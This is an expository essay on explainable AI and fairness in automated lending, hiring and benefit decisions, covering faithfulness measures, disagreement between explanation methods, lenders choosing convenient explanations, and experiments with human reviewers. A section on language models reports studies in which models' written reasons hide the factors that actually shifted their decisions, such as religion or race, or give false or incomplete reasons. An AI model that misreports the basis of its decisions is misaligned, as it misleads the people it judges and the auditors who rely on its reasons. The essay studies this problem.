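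A rejected job applicant may have trouble getting grounds to contest the decision. The employer could choose to report only harmless counterfactuals, a practice Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Checking each trait separately isn't enough, because a model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man but not as a white woman or a man of another race. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

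Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, would make some of this information standard. A good explanation would tell people which changes within their control would have improved the result, and that irrelevant changes, such as belonging to a different group, would not have. This would help Kenji, but it could mislead someone like the invented lender's applicant, who was refused because of a proxy.

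Explanations can also help people find the overlooked facts that Freiesleben and colleagues consider important. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that this is because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. He might not have thought to mention the disorder without the explanation. But he also needs to know enough medicine to see the connection, and many people don't.

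### Górski's case for a justification

Górski thinks that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can use. A bank might tell a customer that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, and would then appear to have met its duty to explain, but the customer would be no better able to respond. Górski calls this "regulatory fiction". In earlier research, Górski and a colleague showed lawyers passages in which software had marked the words that most influenced a classifier. The lawyers were used to facts and arguments, and weren't sure what to make of the marked words.

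Górski's alternative uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion (the "context of discovery") and the reasons that support it (the "context of justification"). People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them. A Polish court that relies on an expert can't just say that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet a similar standard.

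A lender might tell a rejected applicant: "We require an 80% chance of repayment. Among past borrowers in your postcode with your income and debt, 70% repaid." The applicant could dispute the figures, mention their savings or argue that their postcode is weak evidence about their own finances. A list of feature attributions would give them far fewer grounds to contest the decision.

Górski finds support for this in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. In their guidelines, the EU data protection authorities similarly ask organisations to say why they consider certain data relevant, which Vredenburgh's right to explanation would also require.

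A persuasive justification can still be false. Górski's argument draws partly on legal realism, which holds that a judge's stated reasons may differ from what swayed the judge. A lender with the same freedom could invent a respectable reason for a refusal that its model made on other grounds. European law limits this, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Górski would let staff use technical methods to investigate the model and then explain the results in ordinary language, so the justification could be no more accurate than those methods.

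Legal research gives some support to Górski's doubts about current methods. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared several fields of European law and concluded that each needs explanations with different properties, which existing methods don't fully provide. Maxwell and Dumas (2023), in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, identify five purposes behind legal demands for explanation, and contesting a decision is only one of them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars to assess technical explanations and could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. It did not find that they all break the law, and it notes that legal experts may not know some of their technical properties.

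### What a lender would have to disclose, and who would pay

| | What the applicant gets | What the lender has to provide | What the applicant still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and colleagues | The data on file, the share of equally good models that disagree, trial runs and a chance to add facts | Many trained models and staff to review new evidence | Prove that the data are wrong or that a new fact matters |
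| Huang and Grote | Answers to a limited number of "what if" questions | Access to the model, privacy protection and perhaps a case worker | Work out what to ask |
| Górski | The facts, rules and argument behind the decision | Staff who can turn technical results into reasons | Answer those reasons |

The lender would pay most of the direct cost under all three proposals, though it could pass some on to borrowers. Justifications might be the easiest to standardise. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that the law doesn't always require a fully personalised explanation and may accept one written for an average customer. Case workers would cost more. Huang and Grote suggest them because many people don't know which questions to ask, but don't settle how much expense is reasonable.

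Letting applicants question a model could also reveal how it works, even with a limit on questions. If the invented lender returned a score each time, applicants could work out its whole formula with four well-chosen questions. Huang and Grote add that better-off people may find it easier to use what they learn to raise their scores artificially, which would leave others further behind.

Some of the evidence won't exist unless the lender plans for it. For example, a lender that has trained only one model can't report how often equally good models disagree. In *Enabling contestation*, Metikoš (2026) argues similarly that courts developing AI systems should deal with obstacles during development, such as trade secrets that can block explanations, instead of waiting until someone asks for reasons. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether an organisation should automate a decision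 at all if it can't give people enough evidence to contest it.

They also argue that the GDPR may already give Europeans a right to all this evidence when a decision falls under Article 22. The argument is good for overlooked facts, because the article lets people express their point of view, and for the person's own data, because an explanation has to cover it. It is weaker for disagreement between models, because the lender has to explain only the procedure it applied, and it never applied its other 99 models to anyone.

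## Do explanations report the real basis of a decision?

Someone who contests a refusal on the basis of an explanation has to assume that the explanation describes what the model really did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. An explanation can be faithful even when the reason it gives is terrible. If the invented lender blamed its refusal on a short credit history, most applicants would believe it because the reason sounds sensible, although the formula doesn't use credit history.

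### Measuring faithfulness

The most direct check is to explain a model whose workings the researcher already knows, such as the lender's formula. This doesn't work for a closed model, which is the kind that needs explaining. If the explanation is itself a simple model that imitates the closed one, researchers can count how often the two agree:

fidelity = cases where the explanation predicts the model's decision ÷ all cases

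An explanation with low fidelity to a model's outputs is unfaithful, but one with high fidelity may also be unfaithful because, as Rudin argued, two models can reach the same answers from different inputs.

Another check is to change an input that the explanation names and see whether the decision changes. This tests the stated reason directly, but the result depends on the new value. Cutting the refused applicant's debt from 20,000 to 19,000 doesn't change the decision, but cutting it to 10,000 does.

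### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 American data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

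The researchers then ran LIME, a version of SHAP and four other methods on the same cases. They compared the results with several measures, including

feature agreement = inputs on both top-k lists ÷ k

and a stricter one, rank agreement, which counts only inputs that also hold the same position on both lists. If one method lists income, debt and postcode, and another lists postcode, debt and age, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

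Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. For several defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the seven inputs in opposite orders. The methods disagreed even more on German credit records, which have 20 inputs. The researchers also asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

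Newer work on credit data has found similar conflicts. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but LIME ranked owning a home first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. *XALIGN* (2026) compared three methods on the effect of age. According to LIME and one version of SHAP, being very young moved predictions one way and being middle-aged or older often moved them the other way. A second version of SHAP showed the effect of youth but almost no effect at other ages. An auditor checking for discrimination against older borrowers could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the method used.

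*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defends attribution methods by arguing that many of them measure different quantities and so shouldn't be expected to agree. A conflict is informative only if both methods explain the same output and treat unknown inputs the same way. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant whose letter lists "debt" as the main reason with no indication of which quantity the lender measured.

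### Explanations that shift

LIME generates random applicants, so running it twice on the same case can produce two different explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeat runs. But converting age from a number into bands changed SHAP's attribution for age 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. Part of that difference may come from how the two methods define an attribution.

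Explanations can also differ sharply between nearly identical people. Günther and colleagues compared a heart patient with the 50 most similar patients in their data. In one model, age had a positive SHAP value for some and a negative value for others, even among patients of almost the same age. A patient can therefore learn little from a single attribution about how that model makes predictions for similar people.

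Attributions that vary smoothly can mislead too. In another of their examples, the SHAP value for age rises with age across similar patients, yet making the patient in question older lowers the predicted risk. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that ageing raises the predicted risk from 10% to 60% for patients without angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) but lowers it from 80% to 70% for patients with it. One patient in five has angina. Ageing therefore adds an average of 38 points across all patients:

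0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 38

For a patient with angina, the version of SHAP that fills in unknown inputs from the whole pool averages this figure with the patient's own change of −10. The attribution for age rises by 14 points and the attribution for angina falls by 24, so the total is still the correct −10. A doctor who looked only at the values for age would conclude that the model's risk estimate for this patient rises with age, when it actually falls.

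### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Suppose someone explains the invented lender's decisions with the rule "approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 10,000", which leaves out the postcode. Half of each group can get a loan wherever they live. The other half each have an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000, so the rule would approve them all, but the lender refuses those who live in the postcode.

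| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Simple rule approves | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple rule matches the lender's decision | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The average fidelity of 75% is 15 points too optimistic for group B. An auditor who studied only the simple rule would also miss the 30-point gap in approvals. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that these two problems are connected:

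gap in the explanation − gap in the model = difference between the groups' average errors

Error here means the explanation's prediction minus the model's decision, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0. The average error is 0.4 for B and 0.1 for A, and the 0.3 difference equals the gap that the simple rule misses.

They measured fidelity on data about incomes, law students, intensive care patients and defendants. With LIME, the worst-served group's fidelity was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below the average. The largest shortfall was for a neural network predicting whether law students of five racial groups would pass the bar exam. On the defendants' data the shortfall was always less than one point, so the problem can be serious or negligible depending on the model and the data. The worst-served group wasn't always a minority. Retraining LIME's simple models with more emphasis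 on their mistakes narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but didn't always close them.

SHAP had no gaps when it used all the inputs, but only because SHAP values add up to the model's score by design and so always give the same decision as the model. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited explanations to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short.

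In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) trace part of the problem to data. If a dataset contains few people from a minority, a method that approximates the model around one of them has less data to use. They propose that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same kinds of explanation, whatever their group.

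Popoola and Sheppard's test requires similar explanations across groups, which can conflict with requiring equally accurate ones. If a lender deducts a point for belonging to group B, a faithful explanation must mention the deduction to members of B but not to members of A. Faithful explanations would therefore fail the test because the model is unfair, while inaccurate ones that left out the deduction could pass. Similar explanations are evidence of fairness only if someone has checked that they are faithful.

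Correcting an unfair model can also change the explanations of its decisions. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) trained models to predict urinary infections in young children, reoffending, and serious bleeding in heart patients. They retrained each model to have similar error rates for Black people and everyone else, and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs by importance before and after. They measured the similarity of the two rankings with a correlation, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

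| | Infections (7 inputs) | Reoffending (9 inputs) | Bleeding (210 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The lowest figure comes from a network that more or less stopped working after retraining, when its detection rate fell from 52% of infections to about 1%. None of these shifts shows that SHAP was unfaithful, since a faithful explanation should change when the model does. But they do mean that if a lender adjusts its network for fairness, it should recompute the reasons it gives in refusal letters.

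### The party that chooses the explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this ambiguity matters most when the people giving and receiving an explanation want different things. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant can't use against it.

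The bank can influence the result in four ways, each of which it could defend as reasonable:

- **The method.** LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods can each point to a different input.
- **The settings.** These include how LIME weights its invented applicants and how a counterfactual method measures distance.
- **The model.** Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions, and SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each.
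- **The comparison data.** In a small artificial example, comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another. Sudjianto and Burakov's credit simulation showed the same sensitivity.

A bank that explains its decisions with counterfactuals also has many to choose from. For a typical closed model trained on German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. They conclude that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision, so an outsider can rarely prove that the bank chose the wrong explanation. Researchers have also shown that people can produce fair-looking explanations for unfair models. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

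Bordt and colleagues show that a bank can choose a convenient explanation, but not that banks do so. Their claim about true reasons also needs a qualification. Any model produces a definite output for every set of inputs, but there is no single correct way to divide a score among those inputs. A counterfactual is either true or false, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The bank can still choose which true statements to report, as the invented lender did when it mentioned the debt and left out the postcode.

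Bordt and colleagues advise regulators to ignore the explanations. An examiner has to run the model to check that the explanations match it, and with that access can test the model for discrimination directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant usually has no such access and depends on what the lender sends. Where society won't accept any discretion by the lender, Bordt and colleagues would forbid closed models. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on how well such models resist manipulation when the provider has something to hide.

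### Cards, auditors and fixed standards

Günther and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, would keep post-hoc explanations but require the provider to attach a card to each explanation stating what it does and doesn't establish. The German loan advice with its warning about checking accounts is one such card. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative about a model in general, in a precise mathematical sense, if it holds neither for small changes in the suggested result nor for similar applicants.

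Their card for SHAP, written for a doctor, plots the attributions of the 50 most similar patients. It also has a band showing the smallest and largest change in the prediction when one input varies and the rest stay fixed. In the example where the values for age pointed the wrong way, the band is very wide, a sign that the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of ageing.

A lender could still build its card around a convenient counterfactual, but the card would contain testable claims. On the German loan card, for example, the applicant reads that housing has no influence on the prediction. An auditor could change the housing entry and check whether the prediction changes. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies meet the AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems.

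Auditors with the source code and training data could also rerun the lender's explanation software, which would expose tampering and careless settings. Rerunning it wouldn't show which of two reasonable methods was right, so somebody has to choose a method beforehand.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a checklist for reporting how an attribution was calculated, and a regulator could turn a list like this into fixed rules. The commentary on Regulation B already approves two comparisons but lets the lender choose between them. Requiring a single comparison wouldn't make it the only correct one, but applicants could compare letters from different lenders, and auditors would know what to recalculate.

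### When a language model writes its own reasons

An employer can give a CV to a large language model and ask for a verdict and the reasons for it. The written reasons are easier to read than a table of SHAP values, and they can include things that no list of inputs covers, such as an unexplained gap between jobs. But they are weaker evidence of what the model did. An attribution such as a SHAP value is calculated from the model's outputs. Another person can repeat the calculation with the same settings, and its errors have known sources. A written reason is more output from the same model. It may match the basis of the decision, but the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee that.

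One way to test an explanation is to change one detail of the case, ask again and check whether the model's reasoning mentions that detail when the decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test for seven language models released in 2025. A model suggested details that might matter, and the software created pairs of applications that differed only in one of them. The software counted a detail as a hidden bias if changing it shifted approval rates by a statistically significant amount and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

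Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 invented applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

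In the hiring test, the hidden biases moved interview rates by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial biases favoured Black candidates. One model also favoured Spanish speakers. These effects are fairly small, and for about a third of the biases found across all the tasks, the margin of error included zero. In many other cases a model cited the trait, so the researchers didn't count the bias as hidden.

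*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates between racial or gender groups after adding realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models could infer a candidate's group from clues such as the college they attended. Their written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias, which an auditor could have detected by comparing interview rates. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender kept the gap below 2.5%.

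Experiments outside hiring and lending have had more mixed results. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), changing the identities of the people in a question designed to test for social bias strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned identity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own answers help people or programs predict how the models will behave in related cases. An explanation can help predict a model's behavior and still omit the factor that a discrimination claim depends on.

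In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested small models that rejected possible answers to quiz questions with reasons of the form "I ruled this out because a fact is missing". In one of three sets of tests, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, but the other two didn't confirm this. About 32% of the specific reasons were false because the supposedly missing fact was already in the text. An employer's model that made the same mistake would reject people for omitting qualifications listed on their CVs, though applicants could spot the error from the reason alone.

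### Right reasons and wrong advice

A lender can avoid relying on a language model to explain its own decisions by having it write up reasons calculated by other software. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used SHAP values to explain a loan refusal. The model wrote that the biggest problem was the requested term of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. Its reasons matched SHAP's in value, direction and order, so the letter was as reliable as SHAP, but no more so. The model also wrote that a much shorter loan would do most to improve the applicant's chances. Checking the letter against SHAP doesn't test that advice, because the input with the largest attribution isn't always the one whose change would reverse the decision.

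In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of decisions made under explicit rules, such as those for American food assistance and student aid. The rules determined each decision, and a language model only explained it. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation mentioned only the asset limit, which was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

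When several independent reasons each justify a refusal, an explanation gives the person recourse only if it names something they can change about each reason. In six of the seven rule systems, naming one correct reason was almost never enough when more than one applied. Among 20 language models, explanations from the strongest commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

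Checking whether the reasons were correct didn't reveal which explanations would fail. That check scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking a strong language model whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.97. A regulator that checks only whether refusal letters are true could therefore approve many that lead people to reapply and be refused again.

Asking the models to name every rule behind a refusal helped considerably. Calculating all the reasons from the rules and giving them to the model worked even better, providing recourse in an average of 95% of cases across the three small models tested this way. An agency with written eligibility rules can do this, but a lender that uses a neural network has no such rules to supply. Before sending a letter that suggests changes, the lender would have to run the network on those changes.

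## Do explanations help people recognise unfair decisions?

A letter that accurately explains a refusal does little for fairness if nobody who reads it can tell that the decision was unfair. Applicants read explanations to decide whether to complain, officials to decide whether to overrule the model, and auditors to decide whether an organisation should keep using it. Most of the experiments on this question used online workers instead of real applicants and officials.

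### The person judged

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain about invented decisions, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. In one case an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest premium. The insurer could explain this in four ways:

- list how strongly each input counted for or against her
- say how much each input would have had to differ for a better result, which is a counterfactual explanation
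- describe a similar past customer who went on to have an accident
- give the results for groups she belongs to, such as people of her age

When 325 people each saw either one style of explanation throughout or none, the style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. Another 65 people compared all four styles for the same refused person, and the style mattered more to them. They tended to rate the comparison with a past customer as least fair, especially relative to the counterfactual explanation. In interviews, some people objected to judging anyone by what somebody else had done.

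An applicant usually gets one letter from one lender, so the larger group's result is probably closer to real life. The cases were invented, so the study measured whether refusals seemed fair, not whether people could recognise unfair ones.

*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* tested three safeguards in a loan scenario with 267 people: explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's ratings of how well the lender had informed them, and the chance to contest improved their ratings of the process. The study found no evidence that human oversight, which European law relies on heavily, affected either rating.

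In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether more than 160 Mechanical Turk workers could recognise a real flaw in a model. They trained the model on the COMPAS data with race as an input, and being African-American raised a defendant's predicted odds of reoffending by about 19%. Some workers judged this model, and others judged a version trained on corrected data, in which being African-American lowered the odds by about 4%. The cases included defendants whose prediction would have changed if they had been of the other race.

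The best style of explanation depended on the flaw. Explanations of single decisions were better at revealing that the model treated some defendants less fairly than others. In one style, people read that a different race would have changed the prediction. Explanations of the whole model made people more confident that they understood it and more likely to think it was fair. People's existing views about algorithms and the use of race also affected their judgments. A company can therefore influence which flaws people notice by choosing the style of its explanations.

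### The official who can overrule the model

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 American online workers predict, with a model's help, whether borrowers would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers gave each borrower an invented gender and made the women more likely to have paid late, so the model learned to favour men. Some workers saw each borrower's gender. Others saw a university instead, which was a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges.

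Each worker judged ten applicants. The model predicted on-time repayment, which counted as approval, for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some workers also saw a chart showing how much each input had contributed.

People were more likely to call the model unfair when the chart showed gender, but a chart showing a university made no significant difference to their opinion. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't, so even those who could see the bias were more influenced by it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions. One worker wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". People still made fairer decisions than the model alone, with or without the chart.

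The researchers then told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and told some of them which universities were linked with women. They asked everyone to judge ten more applicants. People who had the university chart and knew about this link recognised the bias more often and approved more women than before. Without the chart, knowing about the link changed people's opinion of the model but not their decisions.

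Explaining a proxy therefore seems to work best when people also see the result of an outcome test. But people who received everything decided no more fairly than people who received neither the chart nor the warning. The warning mostly undid the chart's harm. A lender that knows its approval ratio would usually do better to correct the model, though Goyal and colleagues point out that an organisation using someone else's model may be unable to.

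An official also needs to know which decisions to overrule. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. A model recommended an answer for each biography, and people earned a small bonus for each correct answer they gave. The model mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors, so all six of its errors were in line with stereotypes.

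One group saw only the recommendations. For the other two, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the model. The researchers had trained one model on words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance". They chose biographies on which both models agreed, so all three groups received the same recommendations.

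| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men: professors taken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Gap between women and men: teachers taken for professors | 19.0 points | Larger | Smaller |
| Average rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

People shown explanations with gendered words overruled the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those shown explanations with job-related words, according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. But neither kind of explanation improved the ratio of right to wrong reversals. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and following the model every time would have given 57% accuracy.

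Gendered words still roughly halved one of the gaps, which is possible because people can make results more equal without getting better at spotting mistakes. Suppose a model classifies ten women as teachers, but five are professors. If an official reverses four of the ten decisions at random, on average two reversals will correct a mistake and two will create one. The official will be wrong about five women, as the model was, but fewer female professors will miss out on jobs suited to them.

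A loan officer who reverses refusals whenever an explanation mentions a suspicious input will approve some people who can't repay, and may leave other mistaken refusals in place because the stated reasons seem reasonable.

### When a decision seems fairer than it is

People whose explanations showed job-related words rated the model one point fairer than people whose explanations showed gendered words, although its recommendations were the same. They also left larger gaps between women and men than people who saw no explanation. The job-related explanations made the model look fair even though its mistakes followed gender stereotypes.

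Someone who judges a process by its inputs could defend the higher rating, since "faculty" is a better reason than "husband" for calling someone a professor. But the rating was a bad guide to when the model should be overruled. People who gave it the lowest rating reversed 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for people who gave it the highest, but they were no better at picking out the recommendations that were wrong.

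*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes other experiments in which people's ratings did not match the facts. In one, explanations raised people's trust and their ratings of fairness even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair. In another, the outcome mattered most, and people tended to call an unfavourable decision unfair whatever the explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study in which explanations containing no information about a system produced about as much trust as real ones.

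A lender that surveys its customers could therefore find that its letters made refusals seem fairer, even though the letters had only reduced complaints. It could even choose explanations that have this effect. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that providers have an incentive to pick whichever explanation is least likely to reveal unfair treatment. They argue that a better goal is for people to think a system is fair only when it is.

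### The auditor

An auditor interested only in approval rates can count approvals, and some researchers surveyed by Deck and colleagues conclude that audits don't need explanations. Explanations may be more useful for deciding how to address a gap in approval rates once an auditor has found one.

*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes using explanations to determine whether the data misdescribe people because of inequality or accurately describe an unequal society. The framework draws on work by the mathematician Paola Lopez. If the data misdescribe people, the organisation should correct the system, and those affected may have a legal claim. If the data are accurate, changing the model won't remove the inequality.

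Their example is a model that Austria's public employment service designed to predict whether job seekers would find work. The model lowered the predicted chance for women, people with care responsibilities and citizens of non-European countries. People with a predicted chance between 25% and 66% qualified for support. The service expected those above that range to find work without support and those below it to fail even with support.

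The model's weights show the penalty for women, but not whom it harms. Suppose the penalty lowers the prediction by three percentage points. A woman whose chance would have been 26% drops to 23% and loses support, while one who would have been at 68% drops to 65% and gains it.

The weights also don't show whether the penalty reflects a mistake in the data. Lopez considers it accurate because women did have worse chances of finding work, and argues that the same prediction could have helped expose the inequality. An auditor would need labour market data to check whether the penalty is accurate. Fahimi and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about such cases, but no evidence that auditors who use it reach better conclusions.

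### Which claims have good support

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles from a search that ended in September 2022 and found seven recurring claims about explanations and fairness. They criticise all seven without ranking them. Their criticisms and the experiments suggest roughly this order:

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations make decisions seem fairer | Moderate for feeling informed, mixed otherwise | The effect depends on the result, and the impression may be wrong |
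| They help people judge fairness | Good for direct use of a protected attribute, weak for proxies | People often can't tell that an input is a proxy |
| They help find the sources of a gap | Moderate | The answer depends on the chosen definition of fairness |
| They help measure fairness | Weak for outcomes | A model can ignore sex and still produce unequal results |
| They help reduce unfairness | Mixed | Reliance on a trait can fall while gaps remain |
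| They help officials apply their own sense of fairness | Weak | Officials may reverse the wrong decisions |
| They make decisions fair in general | None | A fully explained decision can be unfair, and an unexplained one can have fair results |

Removing a model's reliance on a trait can do harm. Hateful language differs by the group it targets, so a model that ignores those differences may get worse at detecting abuse of a minority.

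Deck and colleagues also point out that researchers in this field often reduce process fairness to which inputs a model uses. An older theory from organisational psychology lists six requirements for a fair process, including accuracy, consistency and a way to correct mistakes. Explanations may help people find bias, but correcting mistakes requires an appeal process.

### What trained readers can do with reasons

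Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments underestimate how much explanations help. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants spent about 12 minutes on the whole survey and earned a bonus of five pence per correct answer. They couldn't question the applicant, look anything up or ask a colleague. One of Goyal and colleagues' participants suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the model was biased. A lawyer with the same suspicion could look up the college in a minute and demand the lender's approval figures.

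*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* gives this reply some support. It argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and it found that explanations made people less likely to accept a model's mistakes in some situations. A lawyer trying to win a case has a strong reason to engage, but an official with a heavy caseload and a deadline may be more like the online workers. Citron found that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right.

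Real cases show that reasons can expose both errors and discrimination, but these cases are consistent with the experiments. Nobody needed technical training to see what was wrong with cutting an Arkansas amputee's care over a lack of "foot problems", or with refusing CK a phone contract despite a very good score. The Finnish credit company used sex and language directly, which is the kind of bias that Goyal and colleagues' participants could also recognise. None of the three cases depended on someone realising from an individual explanation that an innocent-looking input was a proxy.

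These cases also required more than a letter, since each went to a court or tribunal. Lawyers and courts can do far more with reasons than an online worker can, but most refused applicants don't have a lawyer or a court to examine the reasons they are given.

Successful challenges are also much easier to find than failed ones. Someone who reads a plausible but misleading letter and gives up leaves no court record, so a few cases can't show how often reasons expose unfairness. Some of the best-known disputes, including those over the Apple Card, COMPAS and Houston's teacher ratings, began without any reasons being given.
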